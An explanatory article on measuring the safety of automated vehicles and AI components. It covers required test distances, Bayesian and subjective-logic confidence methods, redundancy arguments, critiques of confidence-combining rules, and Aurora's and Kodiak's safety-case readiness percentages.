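The choice of event affects the required test distance even more than the choice of method does. A web page also called *Driving to Safety*, which applies the RAND calculations to other data, lists 3,557 crashes, 513 injuries and 4 deaths per billion km in Germany in 2019. The corresponding failure-free distances at 95 per cent confidence are 0.84 million, 5.8 million and about 750 million km. Burton's post does not specify which collisions its target counts, so its figure of 11.5 million km is hard to interpret.

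### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumed that collisions are independent. They may not be in a fleet that shares one map and one program, because a single map error could send several cars into the same barrier. If collisions came in groups of five, the same average collision rate would mean only a fifth as many separate incidents. A run of 11.5 million km without a collision would then support the limit with 45 per cent confidence instead of 95 per cent.

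The test driving also has to resemble customers' driving. Suppose the test cars drive only by day, the collision rate is ten times as high at night, and customers do a tenth of their driving at night. Customers' overall collision rate will then be 1.9 times the daytime rate, so a test that supports a claim of one collision per 3.85 million km by day supports a claim of about one per 2 million km in real use.

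Finally, the rate has to stay constant, so neither the software nor the traffic around it may change in ways that affect it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025, concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If the evidence would be insufficient even if nothing changed, the claim is certainly overoptimistic. This is a sensible use of the formula, because it can show that a test is inadequate more reliably than it can show that a test is adequate.

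Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the test driving needed. They found that all ten had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could replace road testing entirely. The methods generally save kilometres by making an extra assumption.

### Counting what people knew beforehand

The basic formula ignores what the developer learned about the car before its first kilometre by analysing the design and testing the parts. Bayesian statistics can take account of this knowledge. The assessor starts with a probability distribution for the collision rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results.

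Switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify a shorter test. A flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over all rates, leads to the same 11.5 million km. Jeffreys' prior, a common default that puts more weight on rates near zero, reduces the distance to 7.4 million km. This reduction of about 4 million km comes entirely from the choice of prior, which is not based on measurements. Betschinske and colleagues recommend using the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a better one.

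With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor doesn't need to choose a whole curve. It is enough to state a probability θ that the rate is no higher than some figure ε, which is better than the limit *r*. The calculation then uses whichever prior fits that statement and yields the *least* confidence after the test. For a clean record, the worst prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above *r*, where a vehicle is unacceptable but as likely as possible to survive the test. The resulting confidence that the vehicle meets the limit is

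θe^(−ε*T*) / [θe^(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*rT*)]

Suppose the assessor in the German example is 80 per cent sure, before any road testing, that the car is at least ten times better than required. The car must then drive 6.7 million km without a collision to bring the confidence to 95 per cent. The distance falls to 3.2 million km if the assessor is 90 per cent sure at the start, and rises to 12.6 million km, more than the basic formula gives, if the assessor is 50 per cent sure.

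The method's weak point is the 80 per cent, and how far to trust the evidence behind such a figure is a separate problem. A single collision also leaves the assessor's statement unable to support any confidence, because the worst prior can place the 80 per cent at a collision rate of zero, which the collision has disproved. To continue, the assessor has to add a minimum collision rate, below which nobody believes the car's true rate could be.

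According to the mailing-list contribution, this style of reasoning is more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply it to gradual release. Limited initial confidence justifies limited operation, and if that operation is safe, the added confidence justifies more. The early stages put few people at risk because even a car with ten times the permitted collision rate would have only a 23 per cent chance of a collision in its first 100,000 km. For the same reason, a first stage without collisions is weak evidence that the car is safe.

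### Learning from near misses

Cars have many more close calls than collisions, and extreme value theory is a statistical method for estimating how often collisions will happen from data on close calls. Engineers choose a measure of closeness, such as the time remaining before impact, fit a curve to the most extreme values in the record, and extend it to a time of zero, which represents a collision.

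Suppose that in 100,000 km a car comes within 2 seconds of a collision 1,000 times, within 1.5 seconds 100 times, within 1 second 10 times, and within half a second once. Each half-second step divides the count by ten. Extending the pattern one more step, to zero seconds, gives an estimate of 0.1 collisions per 100,000 km, or one per million km, even though the record contains no collisions.

Betschinske and colleagues describe studies of ordinary driving in which such estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less distance than the basic formula. In the same studies, the results depended strongly on the chosen measure and on details of the fit. For example, if two encounters instead of one had fallen within half a second in the invented record, an analyst might conclude that the last steps divide the count by five. That single extra event would make the estimate four times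 as high, at one collision per 250,000 km.

Extreme value theory also assumes that collisions are an extreme form of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes late, because it will also have near misses. But a car whose detector occasionally misses a pedestrian completely may hit one without having had any near misses first. The method is therefore better suited to known weaknesses than to unknown ones.

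### Simulation and its distance from reality

Simulated kilometres cost little to run, and developers can fill them with difficult situations. If rain at dusk makes up 1 per cent of real encounters and half of the simulated ones, each simulated failure in those conditions counts as 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth, of a failure in the estimate of the real failure rate. This technique, importance sampling, gives the right answer on average if the developer knows how often each condition occurs and the simulated car behaves like the real one.

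The developer can check the car's behaviour by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track, but comparing only passes and failures gives limited evidence. If 300 pairs of runs all agree, the basic formula shows with 95 per cent confidence that the simulator and the track disagree in at most 1 per cent of such runs. A simulated failure rate of one in 100,000 is then good evidence only that the real rate is at most about one in 100. To support a lower rate, the team needs more track runs, even though the simulator was meant to reduce the need for them.

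Comparing measurements is more efficient. If the real car never needs more than 0.8 metres beyond its simulated stopping distance, the developer can add a metre to every simulated stop and count a failure wherever the car no longer clears the obstacle. This works for braking, which follows well-understood physics, but less well for perception. Betschinske and colleagues list the limited fidelity of sensor and environment models among the main barriers to purely virtual testing. In one small example, the TIGARS golf cart failed to detect an obstacle in a blind spot, which had never happened in the virtual tests.

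Scenarios are also hard to convert into kilometres. A developer can estimate how often each type of scenario occurs per hour of driving, simulate the car's response, and add up the expected failures. The total omits any scenario missing from the developer's list, and Betschinske and colleagues found no specific threshold in the literature for how complete the list must be.

### Splitting the problem into parts

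A collision often requires several things to go wrong, and developers can study some of them separately. For example, an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason causes a rear-end collision only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver fails to stop. If there is a close follower in one case in ten, and one in five of those drivers fails to stop, then only one false braking in 50 causes a collision. The permitted rate of false braking is therefore 50 times the permitted collision rate, and the required failure-free distance drops from 11.5 million km to about 230,000 km. This reduction is only as reliable as the one-in-ten and one-in-five estimates, and such estimates are often reported without their uncertainty.

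Redundancy offers a larger saving. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. To allow for the small sample, Werling and colleagues add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

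*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the car as a sealed unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the design cuts the data requirement by a factor of about 100. That factor is calculated from invented numbers, and BMW did not measure it. The estimate is also an average; a 95 per cent bound would take some 270,000 encounters with the sealed car. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) argues more generally that checking sufficient conditions for each component takes smaller data sets than testing the whole vehicle on the road.

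Nearly all of the reduction in testing comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose the radar and lidar both miss the pedestrian in one encounter in 2,000 for some shared reason. The car's failure probability is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁴, about 45 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such event, so the team would probably not notice the problem. To show directly that shared failures are as rare as the estimate requires, the team would need to observe the sensors together for hundreds of thousands of encounters, which would eliminate the reduction in testing. Butler and Finelli had already reached this conclusion about separately written programs. They considered it impossible to establish by experiment that such programs fail independently at the reliability that aircraft need.

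Werling and colleagues do not rely on the simple calculation alone. They acknowledge that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. Their framework uses sensors that work on different physical principles, trains each channel on separate data, and explicitly models shared influences such as rain, which shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop.

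In a longer example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car is allowed to fail in at most one such encounter in 2 million, and the situation arises once in 50 hours of driving, so collecting enough cases on the road is not feasible. The team models the sensors, the brakes and the traffic, and simulates 100,000 encounters. The estimated rate of severe or fatal injury is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the rate for human drivers across all situations combined. High speed is the main source of risk, so the designers limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane. The numbers are again illustrative, but the example shows that simulation can help designers find what to change, as well as saving kilometres of driving. A long road test might have shown only that the car was too dangerous.

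### The gap as a ratio

Rearranging the basic formula turns it into a measure of how much assurance is missing. After *T* kilometres without a failure, the evidence supports a rate of −ln(1 − *C*)/*T*, and this replaces the required distance with a supported rate. Dividing the supported rate by the required rate gives a ratio that is 1 when the evidence is just sufficient and larger when it falls short. If failures have occurred, the appropriate *m* takes the place of −ln(1 − *C*). For the German target at 95 per cent confidence:

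| Evidence | Supported rate | Ratio to required rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million km, no collision | One per 0.67 million km | 5.8 |
| 8 million km, no collision | One per 2.7 million km | 1.4 |
| 8 million km, one collision | One per 1.7 million km | 2.3 |
| 11.5 million km, no collision | One per 3.85 million km | 1.0 |
| 18.3 million km, one collision | One per 3.85 million km | 1.0 |

A ratio of 5.8 means that the test hasn't yet ruled out a crash rate 5.8 times the acceptable rate, not that the car actually crashes that often. A safe car with a short record and a dangerous car with a long one can have the same ratio, so a developer should publish the distance driven and the number of failures alongside it. The developer should also fix the length of the test in advance, because recalculating the ratio every week and stopping as soon as it reaches 1 gives a dangerous car many chances to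 pass.

The ratio is useful for comparing very different shortfalls. Google's 1.3 million miles, if free of deaths, would have given a ratio of about 210 against the American death rate. A flight computer with 100,000 faultless hours and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a ratio of 30,000, which strongly suggests that more testing is the wrong remedy. The same evidence can also produce very different ratios, so a company can make its figure look better by choosing a more frequent event. The car that has covered 11.5 million km without a collision has a ratio of 1.0 against the collision target but 65 against Germany's death rate.

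### When the software changes

Burton's post takes the strict view that every change to the function or its environment means testing must start again. The new errors in the retrained TIGARS classifier are a reason for such caution. Under this rule, the ratio becomes infinite on the day of the update and may never fall to 1. For example, if a test fleet covers a million km a month and the developer releases new software monthly, the ratio cannot fall below 11.5, however good the car is.

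A developer who wants to keep some of the old evidence has to show why it still applies. For a change confined to software, developers usually run recorded sensor data through the new version and look for differences. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this can remove the need for a new road test after each change, provided the developer has validated the replay. Replay is most convincing for detection, because the recording contains everything the sensors received. It is weaker for driving decisions, because if the new software would have braked earlier, the recording can't show what the car behind would have done.

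New sensors are harder to accommodate, because a different resolution or mounting position changes the data. One supplier announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published method for checking such a conversion. They conclude that a change of sensors still requires a full road test.

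## Can confidence in an assurance case be given a number?

The ratio of supported to required failure rate relies on the assumptions that the people who marked the test results made no mistakes, that the tests resembled real use, and that success in them supports the claim at the top of the case. More tests of the same kind won't expose a false assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the effect of such doubts. Let *P* be the probability that a safety argument is correct, *R*₁ the risk if it is, and *R*₂ the risk that people would expect without the argument. The overall risk is

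*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Suppose a shuttle's safety case supports a rate of one serious collision per million trips, and without the case the assessors would expect one per 1,000. If they are 99 per cent sure that the case is correct, the overall risk is about 11 collisions per million trips. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, so halving the one-in-a-million figure with more test driving would hardly reduce it.

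Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a similar probability. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby use such a probability to explain how regulators can certify airliners despite the limits of testing. The regulators already have grounds to believe that the software contains few or no critical faults. Rushby (2017) gives a second reason to want a number. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but only 26 for level D, three levels down. A measure of confidence would help show what a developer loses by omitting the other 45.

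### Discounting a test result

Subjective logic, which the researcher Audun Jøsang developed, divides an opinion about a claim into three weights that add up to 1. Belief is the weight in favour of the claim, disbelief is the weight against it, and uncertainty is the weight not committed either way. For *r* successes and *s* failures, Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics*, calculate

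belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as results accumulate. The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty.

Suppose a team needs a pedestrian detector to be right at least 98 per cent of the time. On 40,000 randomly chosen test images it is right 39,800 times, or 99.5 per cent. The belief is 39,800/40,002, the disbelief is 200/40,002, and the uncertainty is only 2/40,002.

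The team then rechecks 1,000 of the labels and finds 997 correct, which gives a belief of 997/1,002, or 0.995, that a label can be trusted. Trust discounting then multiplies the belief and the disbelief about the detector by 0.995 and adds the weight this removes to the uncertainty. That weight counts neither for nor against the detector, because a result scored against an untrustworthy label is treated as no evidence.

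The team also puts the representativeness of the images at 99.5 per cent. This figure is a judgement not based on a count, so the team enters it as a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01 (0.99 plus half of 0.01 is 0.995). It then discounts the result again, by 0.99.

| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated success rate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
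| Test results alone | 99.50% | 0.50% | 0.005% | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| With the label check | 99.00% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| With representativeness | 98.01% | 0.49% | 1.50% | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The last column is calculated from the beta distribution for each set of weights, a standard curve for an unknown success rate. The final performance estimate of 98.76 per cent is still above the 98 per cent target, but the lower bound has fallen below it. Confidence that the detector meets the target, calculated from the same curve, is about 82 per cent.

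Discounting leaves an uncertainty of 1.5 per cent, which is what a team would have after about 131 tests, so two modest doubts have removed most of the value of 40,000. The result also depends on choices that the formulas do not settle. If the team enters representativeness as a belief of 0.995 and a disbelief of 0.005, the estimate becomes 99.0 per cent and the lower bound 97.2 per cent. Counting half of the uncertainty as success and half as failure is also a convention. Counting all of it as failure in the last step would give an estimate of 98.0 per cent, and counting all of it as success would give 99.5 per cent.

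Herd and Burton tried the method on a network they had trained to recognise German traffic signs. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 95.6 to 99.1 per cent. They then discounted the result for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence scores match its accuracy, and the lower end of the interval fell to 94 per cent. They had not measured how well the images covered the intended driving conditions, so they tried a range of values. The lower end fell to 91 per cent when they assumed 99 per cent coverage and to 70 per cent when they assumed 90 per cent. They recommend assuming a recognition rate of no more than 94 per cent, but acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well such distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

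Work on the method continues. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) covers confidence across a structured argument, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) covers confidence that changes while a system is in service.

### Networks, belief masses and lists of doubts

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain fact to the facts that depend on it. Assessors fill in a table of probabilities for every fact, and software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the other facts when one becomes known. The network's advantage is that it can represent a shared cause of error.

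Bloomfield and Rushby demonstrate this with software that has passed its tests. A mistake in the specification can corrupt both the software and the test oracle, which decides whether a test result is right, so incorrect software may pass. With the probabilities they assumed, incorrect software passes 33 per cent of the time, yet a pass still leaves 99.5 per cent confidence that the software is correct. Most of that confidence comes from the assumptions, which made the software 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before any test. When they required a separate check that the specification was testable, the rate at which incorrect software passed fell to 13 per cent, and confidence after a pass rose to 99.85 per cent.

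They admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and consider the relationships between them more useful than the values. In this case the network did draw attention to the oracle, which had been assumed correct in the original argument.

Filling in the tables is the hard part. Denney, Pai and Habli used five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Herd and Burton report that the three stressed that choosing starting probabilities from judgement alone is problematic. Denney, Pai and Habli also built the network automatically from the diagram of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a diagram doesn't record how sub-claims depend on one another, so the resulting network lacks the only information that would justify its complexity.

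Dempster–Shafer theory, from which subjective logic borrows, lets an assessor leave some probability unassigned. Suppose track trials give a weight of 0.8 to the claim that a shuttle brakes in time and leave 0.2 unassigned. An expert gives 0.6 to the claim and 0.1 to its denial, and leaves 0.3 unassigned. Dempster's rule multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other. It discards the product where the sources contradict each other (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The weight on the claim, called belief, becomes (0.48 + 0.24 + 0.12)/0.92, or 91 per cent. Plausibility, which is all the weight not assigned to the denial, is 98 per cent.

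Rescaling can hide serious disagreement. Suppose two engineers investigate a crash. One is 99 per cent sure that the camera caused it and gives 1 per cent to the software. The other is 99 per cent sure that the lidar caused it and also gives 1 per cent to the software. The software is the only explanation that both allow, so Dempster's rule assigns it 100 per cent. Herd and Burton report Jøsang's reply that critics apply the rule to situations it was never meant for. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. Some methods are hybrids. For example, *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) defines confidence with belief theory and uses a Bayesian network to carry it through the argument.

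A simpler approach, from Goodenough and colleagues, is to count defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim. If reviewers have raised five and the developer has eliminated three, confidence in the claim is 3/5. Herd and Burton emphasise that 3/5 doesn't mean 60 per cent here, and that nobody can combine it with a measured rate. A trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one. Like the number of open entries in a gap register, the score also looks worse after a more diligent search. Five new, unresolved doubts would lower it to 3/10.

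Asaadi, Denney and Pai use a statistical model of the whole system's behaviour to calculate what they call assurance measures. Each gives the probability that a system with learned components has a stated property. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, the property could be that it stays within a set distance of the runway's centreline. An onboard computer could recalculate the probability during taxiing and slow the aircraft when it drops. This probability is closer to something observable than a reviewer's degree of belief, but errors in the model carry over to it, and it does not show whether the chosen property was the right one.

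*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses the related problem of linking measurements to risk. Suppose an operator relaxes the limits on a taxiing aircraft to get more traffic through, and no accident follows. The claims about those limits are now false, but existing methods only identify the broken part of the argument and don't show how the risk has changed. Denney and Pai link their measurements to a model of how each safeguard reduces the risk, so that an analyst can recalculate the risk.

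### Combining sub-claims in Assurance 2.0

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, and that assessors need a positive view of the case, a negative view and an account of the remaining doubts. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging such cases. Assessors first check that every claim follows from its sub-claims, and that each step has a sideclaim stating the conditions under which it holds, such as that a list of hazards is complete. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and either answer each one or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. They must also consider how many doubts remain, because individually minor doubts can add up. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred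 would not be.

Assessors attach probabilities to the claims only after this. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, slides about a tool that colours the doubtful parts of an argument, these probabilities don't determine the overall decision. Assessors use them to track weak and strong parts, and to compare cases when lower-risk systems are allowed weaker cases.

The total depends heavily on how the sub-claims relate to each other. Suppose a safety case claims that a shuttle gives way to pedestrians, and assessors have 95, 90 and 80 per cent confidence in its three sub-claims. The same three figures could belong to quite different arguments:

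| What the three sub-claims concern | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, decision and braking, which must all work; nobody knows how their errors are related | Add the doubts: 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) | 65% |
| Detection, decision and braking, with independent errors | Multiply the confidences | 68.4% |
| Trips by day, at dusk and at night, which carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk | Take the weighted average | 92% |
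| Track trials, simulation and code analysis, each supporting the whole claim but perhaps with the same blind spots | Take the highest | 95% |
| Track trials, simulation and code analysis, with independent blind spots | Multiply the doubts: 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 | 99.9% |

The remaining doubt is 350 times as large in the first row as in the last. Bloomfield and Rushby used to apply the first two rules to every argument. They no longer recommend this because the totals shrink with each layer of the argument, whatever its content, and are very low at the top.

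Bloomfield and Rushby still multiply confidences where each step depends on the one before. Barrett and colleagues had applied the older rules to a claim that a dangerous AI function would be taken out of service within a week. They were 48 per cent confident that monitoring would detect new cyber attacks in time, 81 per cent that staff would then revise the safety case in time, and 56 per cent that staff would then take the system offline in time. Adding the doubts, which total 115 per cent, gives a confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives 22 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that multiplying is exact here, because each later figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

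The new rules also have an odd consequence. Taken literally, they can penalise a developer for gathering more evidence. In one of their examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts, 5 per cent and 10 per cent, leaves a doubt of 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. If the assessors are only 90 per cent sure that the two methods are sufficiently independent, the rule multiplies 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent. The result is 89.5 per cent, which is less than the testing supported alone. The calculation is cautious because it gives no credit for the possibility that the methods overlap.

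Averaging is risky for a different reason. The 92 per cent in the table is a reasonable measure of confidence that the shuttle will behave properly on a trip drawn from the usual mix. The claim that it behaves properly by day, at dusk *and* at night is stronger, and can't be more probable than its weakest part, which is 80 per cent.

### Counterexamples from NASA

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments (*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, 2016; journal version 2017). Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, five used Bayesian networks, and one used weighted averages of scores. For many of the methods, they reproduced the inventors' own example, changed an input, and checked whether the answer changed sensibly.

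Often it didn't. One set of variants had many sub-claims, with high confidence in all but one, and several methods still gave high confidence in the main claim. For instance, a plain average of 19 sub-claims at 99 per cent and one at 5 per cent is 94 per cent, even if the weak sub-claim is that the brakes work.

Another variant changed only how the argument was divided. Two sub-claims with confidence of 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger one into ten sub-claims, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence.

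The Bayesian networks of Zhao and colleagues failed in a third way. Their example was an argument that a system was safe because its developers had eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85 per cent confidence that the list was complete, confidence in safety came to 89.5 per cent. Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list was complete to 0.01 per cent, which meant that it almost certainly left out some hazards, but confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent.

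Other methods were too sensitive to small changes. Cyra and Górski's method included a rule similar to multiplication, so one slightly weaker sub-claim, or a larger number of sub-claims, sharply reduced the overall confidence. Multiplying the confidence in 20 sub-claims, each at 95 per cent, gives 36 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They say they gave up multiplication as a general rule because of observations like those about Cyra and Górski's method. They do multiply confidence in the hazards by confidence in the list, which is a clear improvement. Zhao's example then comes to 76.5 per cent when confidence in the list is 85 per cent, and to 0.009 per cent when it is 0.01 per cent.

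Their other replies depend more on the assessors. They argue that a sub-claim with very low confidence would have failed the logical check before anyone calculated an average. That answers the example of the brakes at 5 per cent, but an assessor might let a sub-claim through at 60 per cent, and the average would then be 97 per cent. Someone who read only the total would miss the weakness, though the individual figures show it. They call the splitting example contrived and say that assessors would have less confidence in each smaller part. They might, but the formula doesn't require it. Weighting the parts by their share of the risk is a better safeguard, because the total stays at 72.5 per cent if the ten parts together keep the original sub-claim's half share.

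Graydon and Holloway's more basic objection was that they knew of little reason to think any of the methods would give trustworthy results when practising safety engineers used them. The methods' inventors usually offered an illustrative example with a plausible answer, and did not usually test the methods in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Bloomfield and Rushby's replies do not answer this objection, because they address the arithmetic and their own examples are also illustrative.

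Refusing to use numbers also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. A number would have exposed the disagreement. As a contrast, Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. The estimates made those doubts easier to ignore.

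### Where more evidence helps, and what remains untested

Confidence calculations are most useful for comparing possible next steps. In the pedestrian detector example, the team could run ten times as many tests, check ten times as many labels, or halve its uncertainty about whether the images are representative. If the error rates stay the same, the extra tests raise the estimate by 0.002 percentage points, the extra label checks by 0.09 points, and the work on representativeness by 0.25 points. The team should therefore stop adding tests and find out how its images differ from the streets where the detector will work. The ranking stays the same if the initial uncertainty about representativeness is half or twice as large, so the team doesn't need an exact figure for it.

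Nobody has shown that these numbers can predict failures. Researchers could test this directly by collecting claims that assessors had given 90 per cent confidence and counting how many turned out to be true. If the assessors are well calibrated, between 84 and 96 out of 100 independent claims should be true. Top-level safety claims would take years to judge, but sub-claims about label accuracy, sensor range or stopping distance could be checked within months. The results would show whether the assessors' inputs are accurate, which the formulas for combining them cannot do.

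Without such checks, a developer could easily meet a required level of confidence by choosing a favourable rule for combining sub-claims. If a regulator required 90 per cent for the main claim about the shuttle, a developer with sub-claims at 95, 90 and 80 per cent would fail under either of the first two rules in the table and pass under any of the other three. The regulator would need to see the reason for choosing a rule as well as the resulting figure.

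## Can a developer measure how close a system is to release?

A confidence figure describes a finished argument, but for most of a project the argument is incomplete. Managers, customers and investors want to know how much work remains before the system can go into service. Two American companies have published their approaches. Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving software for heavy trucks, expresses the state of its safety case as a percentage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, judges each release against twelve criteria and does not combine them into a total.

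### Aurora's readiness percentage

The top claim of Aurora's safety case is that the company's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The number of claims below it depends on how the vehicles are used. According to Aurora (2022), about 200 apply when an operator sits at the wheel, almost 500 when nobody does, and about 550 when customers own and run the driverless trucks themselves.

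Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how the company closes a claim. A team first defines what evidence would be enough. Teams from across the company then collect it, and internal assessors called Safety Case Leads decide whether it meets the definition. They can ask for more evidence, and the claim is closed once they are satisfied.

Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) defines the Autonomy Readiness Measure as a weighted measure of completeness across all claims of the safety case for the launch route. With 500 claims of equal weight, each percentage point would represent five claims. Aurora's letters do not give the real weights. They do give a series of values:

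| Date | Readiness measure | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2023 | 44% | |
| End of June 2023 | 65% | 7.0 points |
| End of September 2023 | 84% | 6.3 points |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% | 2.6 points |
| Mid-April 2024 | 95% | 0.7 points |
| End of October 2024 | 97% | 0.3 points |
| End of January 2025 | 99% | 0.7 points |
| Spring 2025 | Case closed, driverless service begins | 0.3 points |

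The first 49 points took nine and a half months, and the last 7 took about 15 months. At the earlier pace, Aurora would have closed the case around the start of March 2024.

Aurora missed its own dates. Its *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) set out a plan to finish validating the driving software, a milestone called Aurora Driver Ready, by the end of 2023 and to launch by the end of 2024. Aurora had estimated that it would reach the first milestone at about 95 per cent on its readiness measure, with claims about the truck making up the other 5. In mid-January 2024 the measure stood at 93 per cent, and the company merged the two milestones. The measure reached 95 per cent in April, when Aurora's *First Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) still gave the end of the year as the launch date. By the autumn, Aurora had moved the launch to April 2025.

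The share of claims Aurora had closed turned out to be a poor guide to the share of time remaining. The slow finish was probably due in part to waiting for its partners' trucks, since the company needed the final vehicle to complete its validation. But Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) attributes the rise from 97 to 99 per cent to software claims, which the original split had placed mostly in the first 95 per cent. Teams may also close the easy claims first, and some claims can close only when all the parts work together.

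The percentage is an even poorer guide to safety. A safety case needs all its claims, and Aurora's policy was not to launch until the case had closed, so the company could no more remove the driver at 99 per cent than at 44 per cent. Five open claims out of 500 might concern training records or the brakes. The averages that Graydon and Holloway criticised have the same problem, since one very weak sub-claim barely lowered the total.

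### How the percentage can move while the truck stays the same

A ratio of closed claims to all claims depends on what the developer includes in the bottom half. Suppose a company has closed 465 of 500 equally weighted claims. Three office decisions would change the result without anybody touching the truck:

| Decision | Calculation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 / 500 | 93% |
| A new hazard analysis adds 40 open claims | 465 / 540 | 86% |
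| The company drops driving in rain, and 25 open claims with it | 465 / 475 | 98% |
| The 35 open claims receive triple weight because they concern braking and steering | 465 / 570 | 82% |

A company that looks harder for hazards will see its score fall, as happens to a diligent team that keeps a gap register. Narrowing the operating domain raises the score, and may be the right decision. Aurora, for example, launched in limited conditions and planned to add night driving and rain in the second half of 2025. A closed safety case that covers only daytime and dry weather is acceptable as long as readers know about those limits.

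Aurora's published values never fell. This may be because two years of testing exposed no need for new claims, or because Aurora added some but closed others faster. Counts of claims added, removed and reopened would distinguish these possibilities and would be easy to publish. A consistent definition would also help. In 2023 Aurora also described the measure as the percentage of work completed between two milestones, Feature Complete and Aurora Driver Ready. That cannot be literally right, because the measure was already at 44 per cent when Aurora reached Feature Complete.

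The calculation omits hazards that nobody has thought of. Aurora examined 32 fatal collisions involving tractor-trailers on the route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the collision, and Aurora concluded from simulations that none of the 29 would have happened with the software driving. This is useful evidence about mistakes that human drivers make, but a driverless truck could also make mistakes that no human would, and a list of past human collisions cannot include those.

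A second truck company now publishes a similar figure. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak AI, which also plans to run driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, had completed 93 per cent of its long-haul safety case and intended to launch by the end of the year. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* gives 96 per cent for early October, up 12 points since February. Aurora was 15 months from driverless service when its own measure was at 93 per cent, while Kodiak planned to launch in about four. We cannot tell from the two figures whether Kodiak is being optimistic, because each company writes its own claims and chooses its own weights.

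### Counting miles without help

Aurora reports the trucks' behaviour separately, with its Autonomy Performance Indicator. This is the percentage of commercially representative miles on the launch route that the truck covers without needing support from a person on the spot. Miles that the truck drove itself with remote input count towards the percentage. Miles with on-the-spot support also count if Aurora concludes from internal analysis, including simulation, that the software had not required it.

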